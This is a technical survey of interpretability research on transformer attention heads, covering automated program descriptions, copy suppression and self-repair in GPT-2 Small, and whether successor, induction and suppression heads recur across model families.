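Suppose a text has ten tokens. At nine of them, a head gives all its attention to the first token. At the tenth, the only position where the head does something useful, it gives 80% of its attention to an earlier "love" and 20% to the first token. A program that always picks the first token has an overlap of 9.2 / 10.8, or 85%, although it is wrong at the tenth position. Hayes and colleagues see signs of this in Llama-3.2-3B, where many heads mainly attend to the first token but occasionally do something else.

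A fairer score for most purposes would leave out the first token, or correct for resting positions as Elhage and colleagues do.

### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes and colleagues also replaced the attention patterns of heads with the programs' output to see how this affected the model, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by an average of 16% across the three models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so this is a rise in loss of about 0.15. On question-answering tests, the models did no worse with 30% to 40% of their heads replaced. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do.

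Another test by Hayes and colleagues, in which they deleted the same heads instead of replacing them, casts doubt on that conclusion. In TinyLlama, deleting heads harmed performance no more than replacing them until about a quarter of the heads were gone. If the model does equally well without a head, its performance with a program in the head's place can't show that the program captured the head's function. Hayes and colleagues suggest that some improvements in question answering after a few replacements may resemble the effect of pruning, which removes parts a model doesn't need.

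The results are more favourable for the other two models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. Replacing heads with programs gave lower perplexity than deleting them, regardless of the number of heads. On the question-answering tests, though, GPT-2 did about equally well either way until about half its heads had been replaced or deleted.

Even the programs' advantage over deletion in perplexity may come from the choice of baseline. Deletion here is zero ablation, which also removes the constant background that later components may rely on. A program that always attends to the first token restores much of that background, because the vector there varies little from text to text. It could beat deletion without reproducing anything the head does in response to the text. Mean ablation also keeps the background, so it would be a stricter comparison.

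The programs do carry some information about the heads. Programs with higher overlap tended to raise perplexity less when they replaced their heads. But heads that mostly rest should have both high overlap and little effect on the model, so resting may also explain part of this relationship.

### Whose program is it?

For 138 of GPT-2's 144 heads (95.8%), the best program was one that the language model had written for another head. This isn't necessarily a failure, because several heads may do the same thing, and one good program should then serve them all. There may also be many nearly identical programs for attending to the first token, in which case tiny differences in overlap determine which one scores highest.

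When the language model was shown a summary of a particular head, it rarely wrote the best available description of that head. The good fits come mainly from having a large library of programs to choose from, so they are limited evidence of the model's ability to interpret a head. Choosing the best of hundreds of programs also favours chance matches, which is why scoring on new texts matters.

The programs describe only where a head attends. In the replacement test, the head's own value and output weights still determine what it writes. On the IOI task, one program could therefore fit both L10H7 and the Name Movers, despite their opposite effects. The ablation behind L10H7's 76.9% simplified the head's output but not its attention weights. A full test would simplify both the attention weights and the output.

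### Early layers or late layers?

Friedman and colleagues find that heads in later layers are harder to describe, while Hayes and colleagues find that earlier layers are harder to fit. These results don't conflict, because Friedman's group predicts when learned output features are active and Hayes's group predicts where attention goes.

A later head's output features depend on more combinations of input features. Friedman and colleagues point out that the autoencoders may also be worse in later layers. In the survey by Kissane and colleagues, which used different autoencoders, annotators could interpret 97% of a small sample of features in layer 0, but only 60% in layer 8 and 63% in layer 11.

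Attention patterns, by contrast, may become easier to imitate in later layers because more of the attention goes to the first token. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* found that in GPT-2 the first token's share rises after the early layers and stays high. This explanation fits less well with Hayes and colleagues' finding that programs for the first token are especially common in the early layers. But the best program in the library can still fit a head poorly, so this may mean only that the library has nothing better for those heads.

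The same work on sparse attention offers a way to check this. It retrained GPT-2 to use 0.22% of its attention connections, with almost the same loss (3.50 instead of 3.48). In the retrained model, almost no attention goes to the first token from layer 5 onwards, so programs fitted to those layers would get little credit for imitating a head at rest. But retraining partly changed the model. On two tasks, its most important heads overlapped by only 40% to 50% with those of the original.

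### Other automatic descriptions

Several other methods automate part of the work. Cho and colleagues have a language model describe the singular vectors of a head's query, key and value weights, which gives several short descriptions per head instead of one. In one case, they tested a description by setting the corresponding singular value to zero, which damaged the attention score the description was meant to explain. The quality of such descriptions depends largely on the language model that writes them.

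*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) treats attention patterns as images. It trains a vision-style model to fill in missing parts of these images, then uses the model to find patterns that recur across heads and tasks. This could help sort thousands of heads, but it has the same limits as all methods based only on attention patterns.

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of automatic descriptions, covers a method that starts with a neuron instead of a head. It picks a neuron that predicts a certain token, finds prompts that activate the neuron strongly, and then identifies and describes the heads responsible.

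### What the text alone leaves out

A program that sees only the text can't follow a head that responds to information added by earlier layers. Luger and colleagues traced such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written features for Zambia there. The later head responded to the mismatch between the two countries.

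When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. No rule about the word "a" would predict these changes, and a program would have to identify which countries the text is about to do so.

L10H7 poses the same problem, because the next-word prediction it responds to isn't in the text. A Python program could guess at that prediction with a shortcut, such as attending to recent nouns, but it would need its own language model to reproduce the head's attention reliably.

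## What the account explains about the rest of the model

L10H7 responds to what earlier heads predict, so disabling an earlier head also changes L10H7's output. When a component is ablated, later components often make up for part of the loss, so the ablated component looks less important than it was. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and copy suppression explains one form of it.

The best-known example comes from the IOI task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed GPT-2 Small's three Name Movers, the heads that copy the correct name to the output. The logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

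### Less to suppress

Without the Name Movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" less and lowers its logit less. This offsets part of the effect of removing the Name Movers, though the head doesn't detect the damage or take over their function.

McDougall and colleagues measure each component's part in the repair by comparing its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, x, with its contribution afterwards, y:

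share of component c = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ), summed over all components after the Name Movers

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Component | Before | After | Change | Share of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | −1.5 | −0.7 | +0.8 | 40% |
| Backup head | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1.0 | 50% |
| MLP | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 10% |

The negative head provides 40% of the repair even though it still works against the correct name afterwards.

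In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the net repair. McDougall and colleagues attribute nearly all of this to copy suppression, because the two heads lose their preference for the correct name once the Name Movers' normal signal is gone. Because the repair is net, the 39% also depends on components that make things worse. If the MLP in the example had changed by −0.8 instead, the negative head's share would be 80% and the backup head's 100%. It is also unclear which heads the ablation covered, because the paper's text mentions all three Name Movers but the caption of its plot mentions only those in layer 9.

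### Backup heads

Backup heads repair the loss differently. They can also copy names, but they attend less to a name that the Name Movers have already copied.

| Head type | While the Name Movers predict "Mary" | After their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit | Attends less, so lowers the logit less |
| Backup | Attends little to "Mary" | Attends more and raises the logit |

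Gong and colleagues found that the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when they removed the Name Movers. When they also held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. The backup heads' response therefore helps preserve the model's answer.

The method for finding backup heads ablates each head twice, once with the Name Movers in place and once without them, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the Name Movers, lowered the 94% figure to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

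The method is designed to find heads whose influence grows, so it should miss L10H7, whose influence shrinks when there is less to suppress. The evidence is also much weaker outside this task. Across twelve test cases involving several kinds of head, the rank correlation between the method's scores and the measured repair averaged only 0.12.

### Reading the connections from the weights

The weights show how a Name Mover's output affects a later head's attention. McDougall and colleagues compute

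M = Eᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK E

where W_OV belongs to the Name Mover, W_QK belongs to the later head, and E holds the effective embeddings. In effect, the Name Mover copies a name, the later head uses the result as its query, and the calculation scores every possible name as a key. This is an example of Q-composition.

They ran this for 141 names and ranked the copied name each time. If the Name Mover's output does not affect a head, the median rank should be about 71. The table shows the results for the two Name Movers in layer 9.

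| Later head | Role | Median ranks of the copied name |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative | 1 and 1 |
| L11H10 | Negative | 1 and 1 |
| L11H2 | Backup | 141 and 141 |
| L10H2 | Backup | 139 and 138 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 138 and 136 |
| L11H9 | Backup | 39 and 106 |
| L10H0 | Name Mover | 112 and 140 |

The negative heads attend most to the copied name, and most of the backup heads attend to almost any other name first. L11H9 doesn't fit the pattern. L10H0 is classified as a Name Mover, but it also tends to avoid names that earlier heads have copied, so Name Movers and backup heads are not clearly distinct.

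### What the predicted name leaves out

These rankings show that later heads respond to the Name Movers' output, but not which part of it they use. To find out, McDougall and colleagues ablated the Name Movers and L10H7 and split the resulting change into the part along the correct name's unembedding and the rest. They then fed each part separately into the queries of later heads, holding normalisation fixed.

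The direction of the predicted name explained part of the negative heads' response, but leaving it out made little difference for most backup heads. The experiment that added scaled copies of L9H9's output to the query supports this. Copies along the name's unembedding raised the negative heads' attention to the name but didn't consistently lower the backup heads' attention to it.

Copy suppression explains much of what the negative heads contribute to self-repair, while the backup heads mostly use another, unidentified signal from the Name Movers.

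*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) offers a possible explanation for backup heads, called the iterative inference hypothesis. Earlier layers might write a signal that a name needs copying, and the first head to copy the name might cancel the signal. If that head is missing, the signal stays and a later head responds to it. When Rushing and Nanda gave backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names. Backup heads also copy names on some ordinary text with nothing ablated. Rushing and Nanda treat the hypothesis as speculative, and note that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups of this kind.

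### How L10H7 hides L11H10

L11H10 suppresses a copied token less when L10H7 has already lowered it, and this distorts estimates of both heads' importance.

Suppose that L10H7 normally lowers a token's logit by 1.5 and L11H10 lowers it by another 0.5, but that L11H10 alone would lower it by 1.2.

| Heads removed | Remaining suppression | Apparent importance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | – |
| L10H7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
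| L11H10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 2.0 |

Ablating L10H7 gives it an apparent effect of 0.8, about half of what it actually writes. L11H10 looks minor even though it could produce most of the effect alone. The two separate estimates add up to 1.3, well below the 2.0 that the heads provide together. Measuring L10H7's direct effect avoids underestimating that head, because L11H10 then still receives L10H7's normal output.

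On ordinary text, the connection between the two heads accounts for about half of L10H7's indirect effect on loss but barely affects the KL divergence. McDougall and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with identical values. Removing one position moves all the attention to the other, so the head's output stays the same. Ablating each position separately would suggest that neither matters.

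### Self-repair on ordinary text

The IOI sentences are an unusually tidy case. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, by replacing one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

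Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

One cause is the final normalisation. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, of which a head supplies 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the divisor by a factor of 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but they advise treating the figure as a rough indication.

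Another cause of self-repair resembles copy suppression. Some neurons in the last MLP normally suppress a token that an earlier head promotes, and they suppress it less when that head is removed. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. L10H7 is therefore one example of a wider pattern, but it accounts for far less than 39% of self-repair in general.

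Normalisation doesn't explain most of the backup heads' behaviour on IOI. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the known backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in influence.

### A response that is always present

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the Name Movers' signal in steps instead of removing it. They argue that the response called "self-repair" is always present and that ablation only reveals it, although the name suggests that a component switches on when something breaks.

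For each IOI sentence they made a partner with the two names exchanged. They then set the output of the two layer-9 Name Movers anywhere between its value on the original sentence (a dose of 1) and its value on the partner (a dose of −1). At 0 the signal favours neither name. They modelled each later head's contribution to the correct answer as a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

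A head with a baseline of 0.3 and a slope of −0.3 contributes nothing at a dose of 1 and 0.3 at a dose of 0. An ablation would make it look like a backup that had switched on, although it follows the same rule at every dose.

Seven of the ten testable heads in layers 10 and 11 fitted a line, all with negative slopes. L10H7's slope was −0.886, and the next steepest, that of the backup head L11H2, was −0.127. This strongly supports the view that L10H7 continuously opposes what the Name Movers write. The slopes also tended to be steeper in heads whose query weights align with the Name Movers' output, while key and value weights showed no such relationship. This agrees with the evidence from Q-composition.

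L11H10's response fit a line only once Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 along with the Name Movers, which also made the slope nearly four times as steep. So L10H7 had been masking most of L11H10's response, as the account of the two heads predicts.

It is less certain that the response is linear than that it is continuous. Ahmad and colleagues checked the straight line at extra doses between the ones they had fitted, and in their tests on four larger models, slightly curved lines predicted such doses better than straight ones. The backup heads' slopes are also small compared with the increase Gong and colleagues found, although the two groups altered different sets of heads and measured different effects.

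The method exposes a problem with mean ablation. Replacing L9H6's output with its average is equivalent to applying a different dose to each pair of sentences, and for 40% of pairs the dose fell outside −1 to 1. Averaging the results across pairs therefore mixes the effects of removing the signal with those of reversing and exaggerating it.

Corrections seem to be common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes a mechanism by which layers correct one another several times on nearly every token. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that the self-repair of L9H9 increased during fine-tuning on IOI sentences, even though nothing was ablated during that training. The paper suggests that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, may encourage backup heads. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy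 suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so copy suppression doesn't require dropout.

### Confidence and calibration

Copy suppression should also make the whole model less confident, since it lowers tokens to which the model already gives high probability. McDougall and colleagues checked this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. They compared the entropy of the final predictions with and without each head's direct output. Most heads lower the entropy. L10H7 raises it more than any other head, and L11H10 and L8H10 also stand out.

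Lowering a model's confidence is useful only if the model was too confident. A model is well calibrated if the tokens it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. McDougall and colleagues use a score that is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always certain, whether or not it is right. Most heads increase this overconfidence score, and L10H7 reduces it more than any other head.

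The paper also states that removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This contradicts the previous result, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. One of the two statements probably has the direction reversed. The entropy measurements and the "love and war" example both suggest that L10H7 reduces confidence, so the error is more likely in the statement about removal.

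### Why negative heads form

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why training produces such heads, and they stress that the reason a head first forms may differ from its main use in the finished model.

The first theory is that negative heads prevent overconfidence. Raising a token's probability from 98% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.01 if that token comes next. If a different token comes next and its probability has fallen from 2% to 1%, the loss rises by 0.69. A head that holds back very confident predictions could therefore lower the average loss. The calibration results fit this theory, but they also fit the others. Models also have more general ways to adjust confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that write in directions the unembedding maps almost to zero and act through the final normalisation. Preventing overconfidence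 doesn't by itself explain why L10H7 targets copied tokens in particular.

A toy model in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) complicates it further. The model has one layer and two heads and was trained to sort numbers. On some data, one head learned to copy numbers and the other to suppress the same numbers. Ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss and the entropy, so this head had been making the model more confident. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppression lowers confidence when copying is often wrong and raises it when copying is usually right. However, the two heads are in the same layer, so the suppressing head can't respond to what the copying head has written, and it is only loosely comparable to L10H7.

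The second theory is that early heads learn to copy words too freely and negative heads then learn to undo the excess. McDougall and colleagues proposed testing this on models saved during training, and Dahiya and Blondin have since done so. Early in training, three Pythia models gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on IOI, and a group of heads was already copying the wrong name. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages improved the logit difference by 0.29 to 0.80. The head that would later suppress the name was still almost inactive, but in the 160-million-parameter model its attention to the repeated name rose to 85% over the next thousand training steps.

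Dahiya and Blondin also copied the mature head's weights into the early models. This closed between 35% and 68% of the gap in logit difference between the early and the fully trained models. Much of the information the head needs was therefore available before the head learned to use it. Events happened in a similar order in two GPT-2 models from a separate project.

An earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), found that Pythia's suppressing heads emerge over about the same period as its Name Movers. This is compatible with Dahiya and Blondin's finding, because the harmful copying they describe comes before the model can do the task at all.

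The third theory is that sharing one matrix between embedding and unembedding gives a model a tendency to repeat the current token, and negative heads cancel it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia uses separate matrices and still has negative heads. But the strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found are all in models that share the matrix, so sharing may make suppression stronger.

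The theory about naive copying has the best support of the three because it predicted an order of events that researchers later observed. The order alone doesn't prove that copying causes suppression to form. Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data could produce the same order, and that settling the question would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

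## Whether the same kinds of head appear in other models

The account of L10H7 is almost entirely about one head in one small model from 2019. It would be more useful if other models had the same head, but "the same head" could mean three different things.

| Claim | What it means for a head in another model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | It reacts to the same situations with the same effect on the output | Scores on ordinary text, covering what the head writes as well as where it attends |
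| Same mechanism | Its weights produce the behaviour in the same way | QK and OV tables, the sources of its inputs, and interventions on those inputs |
| Same importance | The model relies on it as much | Ablation on ordinary text, compared with the model's loss and its other heads |

The position "layer 10, head 7" in GPT-2 Small is little help in finding the same kind of head in another model. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 7 to do the same job even in a second model with the same design and training data. A job can also move between heads as a single model trains. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that a Pythia head may do a job at one point in training and later do it weakly or not at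 all, while the model's overall method for the task stays the same.

Trott requires two heads to share a function before calling them the same, and adds further kinds of match, such as similar depth in the model or similar timing during training. To test these, Trott followed previous-token heads through nine training runs with different random seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation. The heads' positions varied much more. The study measured only attention, so it doesn't show that the models use these heads in the same way. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that nobody has settled whether retrained models converge on the same circuits or only on similar ones.

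### Copy suppression in Pythia and Llama-2

McDougall and colleagues looked for copy suppression in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models and in two sets of small research models. They chose positions in OpenWebText where the logit lens's top prediction was a token already in the text. They then measured how much each head lowered that token's logit through the information it moved from the earlier occurrence.

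Suppressing heads appeared in every model family. The clearest cases in Llama-2 were L26H28 in the 7-billion-parameter model and L30H24 in the 13-billion-parameter one, which also suppressed the repeated token on random text. In their models, 75% to 81% of the layers come before these heads, close to the 83% before L10H7. This is only weak evidence that the heads are similar in other ways, because any head that responds to predictions has to come after the layers that make them.

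The score measures behaviour, so a head could score well by attending to prominent nouns and lowering their logits, whether or not the model predicts them. The query-key table makes this unlikely for L10H7, but McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic account of the heads in larger models. Building the same tables for Llama-2 would take some care, because its attention scores also depend on the distance between tokens, and the first MLP's output may not be the right vector to represent a token in that model.

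The effects on individual logits were much smaller in Llama-2 than in the smaller models. McDougall and colleagues suggest that copy suppression is spread across more heads in models that have more of them. This is plausible because Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads, and ten heads that each lower a token's logit by 0.15 have the same total effect as one that lowers it by 1.5. But the larger model could also suppress copying less overall. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to add up the effects of all the suppressing heads, or ablate them together and measure the loss.

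On the IOI task, the effects in Llama-2 were smaller still, and the heads no longer divided into some that made the correct name more likely and others that made it less likely. McDougall and colleagues infer that larger models do the task differently, perhaps without attending directly back to the name. That would explain the missing negative heads without ruling out copy suppression, since a head that suppresses confident copies has no effect when no earlier head makes one. Some Llama-2 heads suppress copies on ordinary text but not on repeated random tokens, so a search that used only the narrow tasks would have missed them.

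### The same rule with the opposite result

Pythia's suppressing heads help with indirect object identification (IOI) instead of working against the right name. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* explains that the model already strongly predicts both names before these heads act, and the heads lower the more repeated name, which is the wrong answer, more than the other.

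In this invented example, both heads follow the same rule:

| Model | Logits before the head (Mary, John) | Change from the head | Mary's lead, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12, 8 | −1.5, 0 | 4, then 2.5 |
| Pythia | 10, 9.5 | −0.5, −2 | 0.5, then 2 |

"Mary" is the right answer in both rows. In GPT-2 Small, the head reduces the lead of "Mary" because earlier heads have already selected that name. A head's contribution to a task therefore depends on what the rest of the model has predicted, so comparing two models by their scores on IOI could make heads that follow the same rule look like different kinds of head.

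Models that behave the same way don't necessarily have the same parts, either. Dahiya and Blondin found that the early phase in which Pythia prefers the wrong name occurred in all nine further training runs they examined of the 160-million-parameter model. Related reversals in what helps and harms the prediction appeared in GPT-2 and in OLMo, another open model. Dahiya and Blondin are careful not to claim that these models share a circuit.

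### Successor heads in three families

In *Successor Heads*, Gould and colleagues report successor heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 families, with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large has none. In Pythia-1.4B, the behavior is heavily concentrated in one head, L12H0, which scores eight times as high as the next-best head.

Because the succession score covers only what a head writes, Gould and colleagues checked further, but in fewer models each time.

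| Check | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features for a number's last digit | Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and a retrained GPT-2 Medium | Similar features in all three |
| Succession on Roman numerals, which the score leaves out | GPT-2 models, larger Pythia models and Llama models | High in all the Pythia models tested, variable elsewhere and poor in the original Llama-7B |
| Predicting the successor from the first MLP's output without the head | GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B | Correct for less than 1% of tokens |
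| Contribution to loss on ordinary text | Pythia-1.4B | Succession is the largest category, but under half of the total |

The first-MLP check showed that the successor was not already available before the head acted. Without the head, the models' early state led to ordinary continuations, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday".

Gould and colleagues conclude that successor heads use similar last-digit features "in all cases". Their evidence supports this for two Pythia models and one GPT-2 model, but for Llama-2 it supports only a claim about behaviour. The evidence on the heads' importance comes from one model, so it doesn't show whether larger models rely on them more or less.

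### Induction heads in ordinary language models

Induction heads have the strongest record of recurring across models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found small groups of them in five models, ranging from three heads out of 256 in a version of OLMo to eleven out of 384 in Pythia 410M. The paper concludes that the number of induction heads doesn't grow in proportion to the total number of heads. The counts depend on the screening method and threshold, and for GPT-2 Small they range from three to six.

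*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) adds some evidence from the weights. It computes a number that reflects how strongly a head's attention is tied to position. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with lower values tended to be better at induction, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74. This makes sense, because an induction head has to find a matching token wherever it occurs.

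However, the ten strongest induction heads lay within the lowest 7% to 30% of values. In a model with 400 heads, the lowest 30% would be 120 heads, far more than the handful that do induction. The paper therefore describes a low value as necessary but not sufficient for a head to do induction. Induction heads in different models share this property of their weights, but that is far from showing that they share a mechanism.

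### Induction under a different training objective

The models discussed so far all learned to predict the next token. A masked diffusion language model instead learns to fill in hidden tokens, using the text on both sides of each gap. It generates text by filling in more gaps at each step. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small models of both types with the same architecture and data to see whether induction heads would form in each.

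Catruna and Radoi tested the models on sequences of 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. For the diffusion models, they hid tokens in one copy and left the other copy visible. The score was the gain in the correct token's log probability compared with a sequence without the repeat. Two-layer diffusion models gained 4.13 when the visible copy came first and 4.07 when it came second. A gain of 4.13 multiplies the probability by about 62. One-layer models scored close to zero regardless of training method.

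The diffusion models' advantage over ordinary models came entirely from having visible neighbours on both sides of the gap. When the only visible neighbours were to the left, the two-layer diffusion models scored 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the ordinary ones. With visible neighbours on both sides, the diffusion models scored 4.39.

The underlying circuit has two branches. Some heads in the first layer copy information from the token before the gap, and others from the token after it. Induction heads in the second layer use this information to find the same surroundings in the other copy. Take the text "Barack Obama spoke … Barack [gap] spoke", where the model has to fill in "Obama":

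| Part of the match | Ordinary model, predicting after the second "Barack" | Diffusion model, filling the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "I am at Barack", from the token's own embedding | "The token before me is Barack", from a first-layer head |
| Key at "Obama" | "The token before me is Barack", from a first-layer head | The same |

A second group of induction heads makes the equivalent match on "spoke", the token after the gap. The difference in the query comes from the training objective. Every gap has the same embedding, so an induction head can't distinguish between gaps until an earlier head has added information about the tokens around each one.

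Catruna and Radoi confirmed this by splitting the attention scores into pairs of components. The pair in which the same first-layer pathway supplies both query and key contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, and every other pair contributed less than 2.4. They found the same arrangement in all six diffusion models they analysed, although the head numbers differed.

Ablation also supports the account. Removing either the main previous-token head or the main next-token head in a two-layer model lowered the score by about 2. When the text before the gap pointed to one answer and the text after it to another, the models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing one of the two heads shifted the prediction towards the answer the other head supported.

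The evidence about the output is weaker. In a random sample of 26 tokens, one representative induction head tended to raise the logit of the token it attended to. Across the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the head's weights alone would raise the attended token's logit more than any other for only about one token in five, though this is far above chance. Several induction heads act together in each model, so they may copy more reliably as a group.

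The diffusion models perform induction, as ordinary models do, but by a partly different mechanism. The weight analysis covers only the diffusion models, so the contrast with ordinary models relies on the earlier account by Elhage and colleagues. The models are tiny and have no MLPs, and those in the circuit analysis also have no layer normalisation. Every test of induction used random tokens, so how much such heads matter to a diffusion model on real text is unknown.

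### Suppression in newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the OpenWebText test for copy suppression on a model newer than Llama-2, so the evidence for individual copy-suppressing heads on ordinary text covers only models from 2023 or earlier. Later studies describe related behaviour, but they measure whole layers or find something different.

The closest match comes from Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three items, such as cities in China. At each step, the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers, including those the model had already given. From about layer 28, attention to the earlier answers lowered those answers' logits. For example, after "Beijing, Shanghai", the model still promotes both cities before suppressing them in favour of "Guangzhou". The process has the same three steps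 as copy suppression in a single head, but they are spread over whole layers.

Yan and Jia found that individual heads didn't divide cleanly into those that promote answers and those that suppress them. Heads that promoted answers more often also tended to suppress them more often. However, their test isn't well suited to finding negative heads. It counts a head as suppressing a token if its effect on the logit is more than one standard deviation below the layer's average. In a layer with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, a head that raises a logit by 0.2 would count as suppressing it. A head also counts as doing both if it promotes one answer and suppresses another.

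*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" in recent open models, including Gemma 3. When the question contains "not", some heads that normally help retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain" and so support "Madrid" less strongly, which lowers the model's preference for it. These heads differ from negative heads because their contribution can remain positive. If it falls from 2 to 0.5, removing the head would lower the logit of "Madrid" further, while removing a negative head would raise it. A head like L10H7 would also have no earlier occurrence of "Madrid" to attend to, because the word isn't in the question.

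*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found some direct suppression. When the negated term was "Europe", attention in the middle layers lowered the logits of "europe", "european" and "Europeans", much as L10H7 lowers those of related forms of a word. Attention more often promoted a suitable alternative. The paper measured all the heads in a layer together.

The heads in Qwen3-14B that work against the model's choice from a list are better candidates for copy suppression, because researchers have already identified them individually. To find out whether these heads suppress copying in general, researchers would need to score them on ordinary text and check whether their attention follows the model's predictions.

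## Whether a single head is the right unit to explain

Llama-2 may spread copy suppression over more heads than GPT-2 Small does. If so, a perfect account of any one of those heads would explain only part of the behaviour. The successor head has the opposite problem, because it handles acronyms and copying as well as succession. For these reasons, some researchers have looked for units other than heads, and others have changed the models themselves.

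### A rule that neither head holds alone

One head can't favour "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" without mixing the two up, but two heads together can avoid the mistake. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains how, using a small model trained on rules of this kind with arbitrary tokens. Here is the same solution in words, with invented numbers:

- The predicting head attends from each word to itself. It raises "mind" by 3 at "in" and "bay" by 3 at "at", whether or not "keep" came earlier.
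- The cancelling head attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current word and writes the exact opposite of the predicting head's output.

| Text | Predicting head | Cancelling head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | mind +3 | 0 | mind +3 |
| stay … in | mind +3 | mind −3 | 0 |
| keep … at | bay +3 | 0 | bay +3 |
| stay … at | bay +3 | bay −3 | 0 |

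The rule about "keep" exists only in the two heads combined. Someone who studied each head alone would conclude that the predicting head predicts "mind" after every "in" and that the cancelling head suppresses "mind" and "bay". The division is less neat in trained models, where each head implements a share of the rules.

Anthropic had introduced the idea two months earlier under the name attention superposition, proposing that a layer can hold more attention behaviours than it has heads by spreading each behaviour over several heads. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reports that small one-layer models did this when they had to learn more conflicting rules than they had heads. Each rule involved at least two heads, and the researchers warned that studying one head in isolation could mislead. After working out the two-head solution, though, they were no longer sure that "superposition"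 was the right word. Two heads can handle many of these rules without error, so the example shows that a conditional rule can be split between heads more clearly than it shows a shortage of heads.

### Is this common in language models?

As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear when several heads are viewed together. The line-breaking heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't qualify, because each is interpretable by itself.

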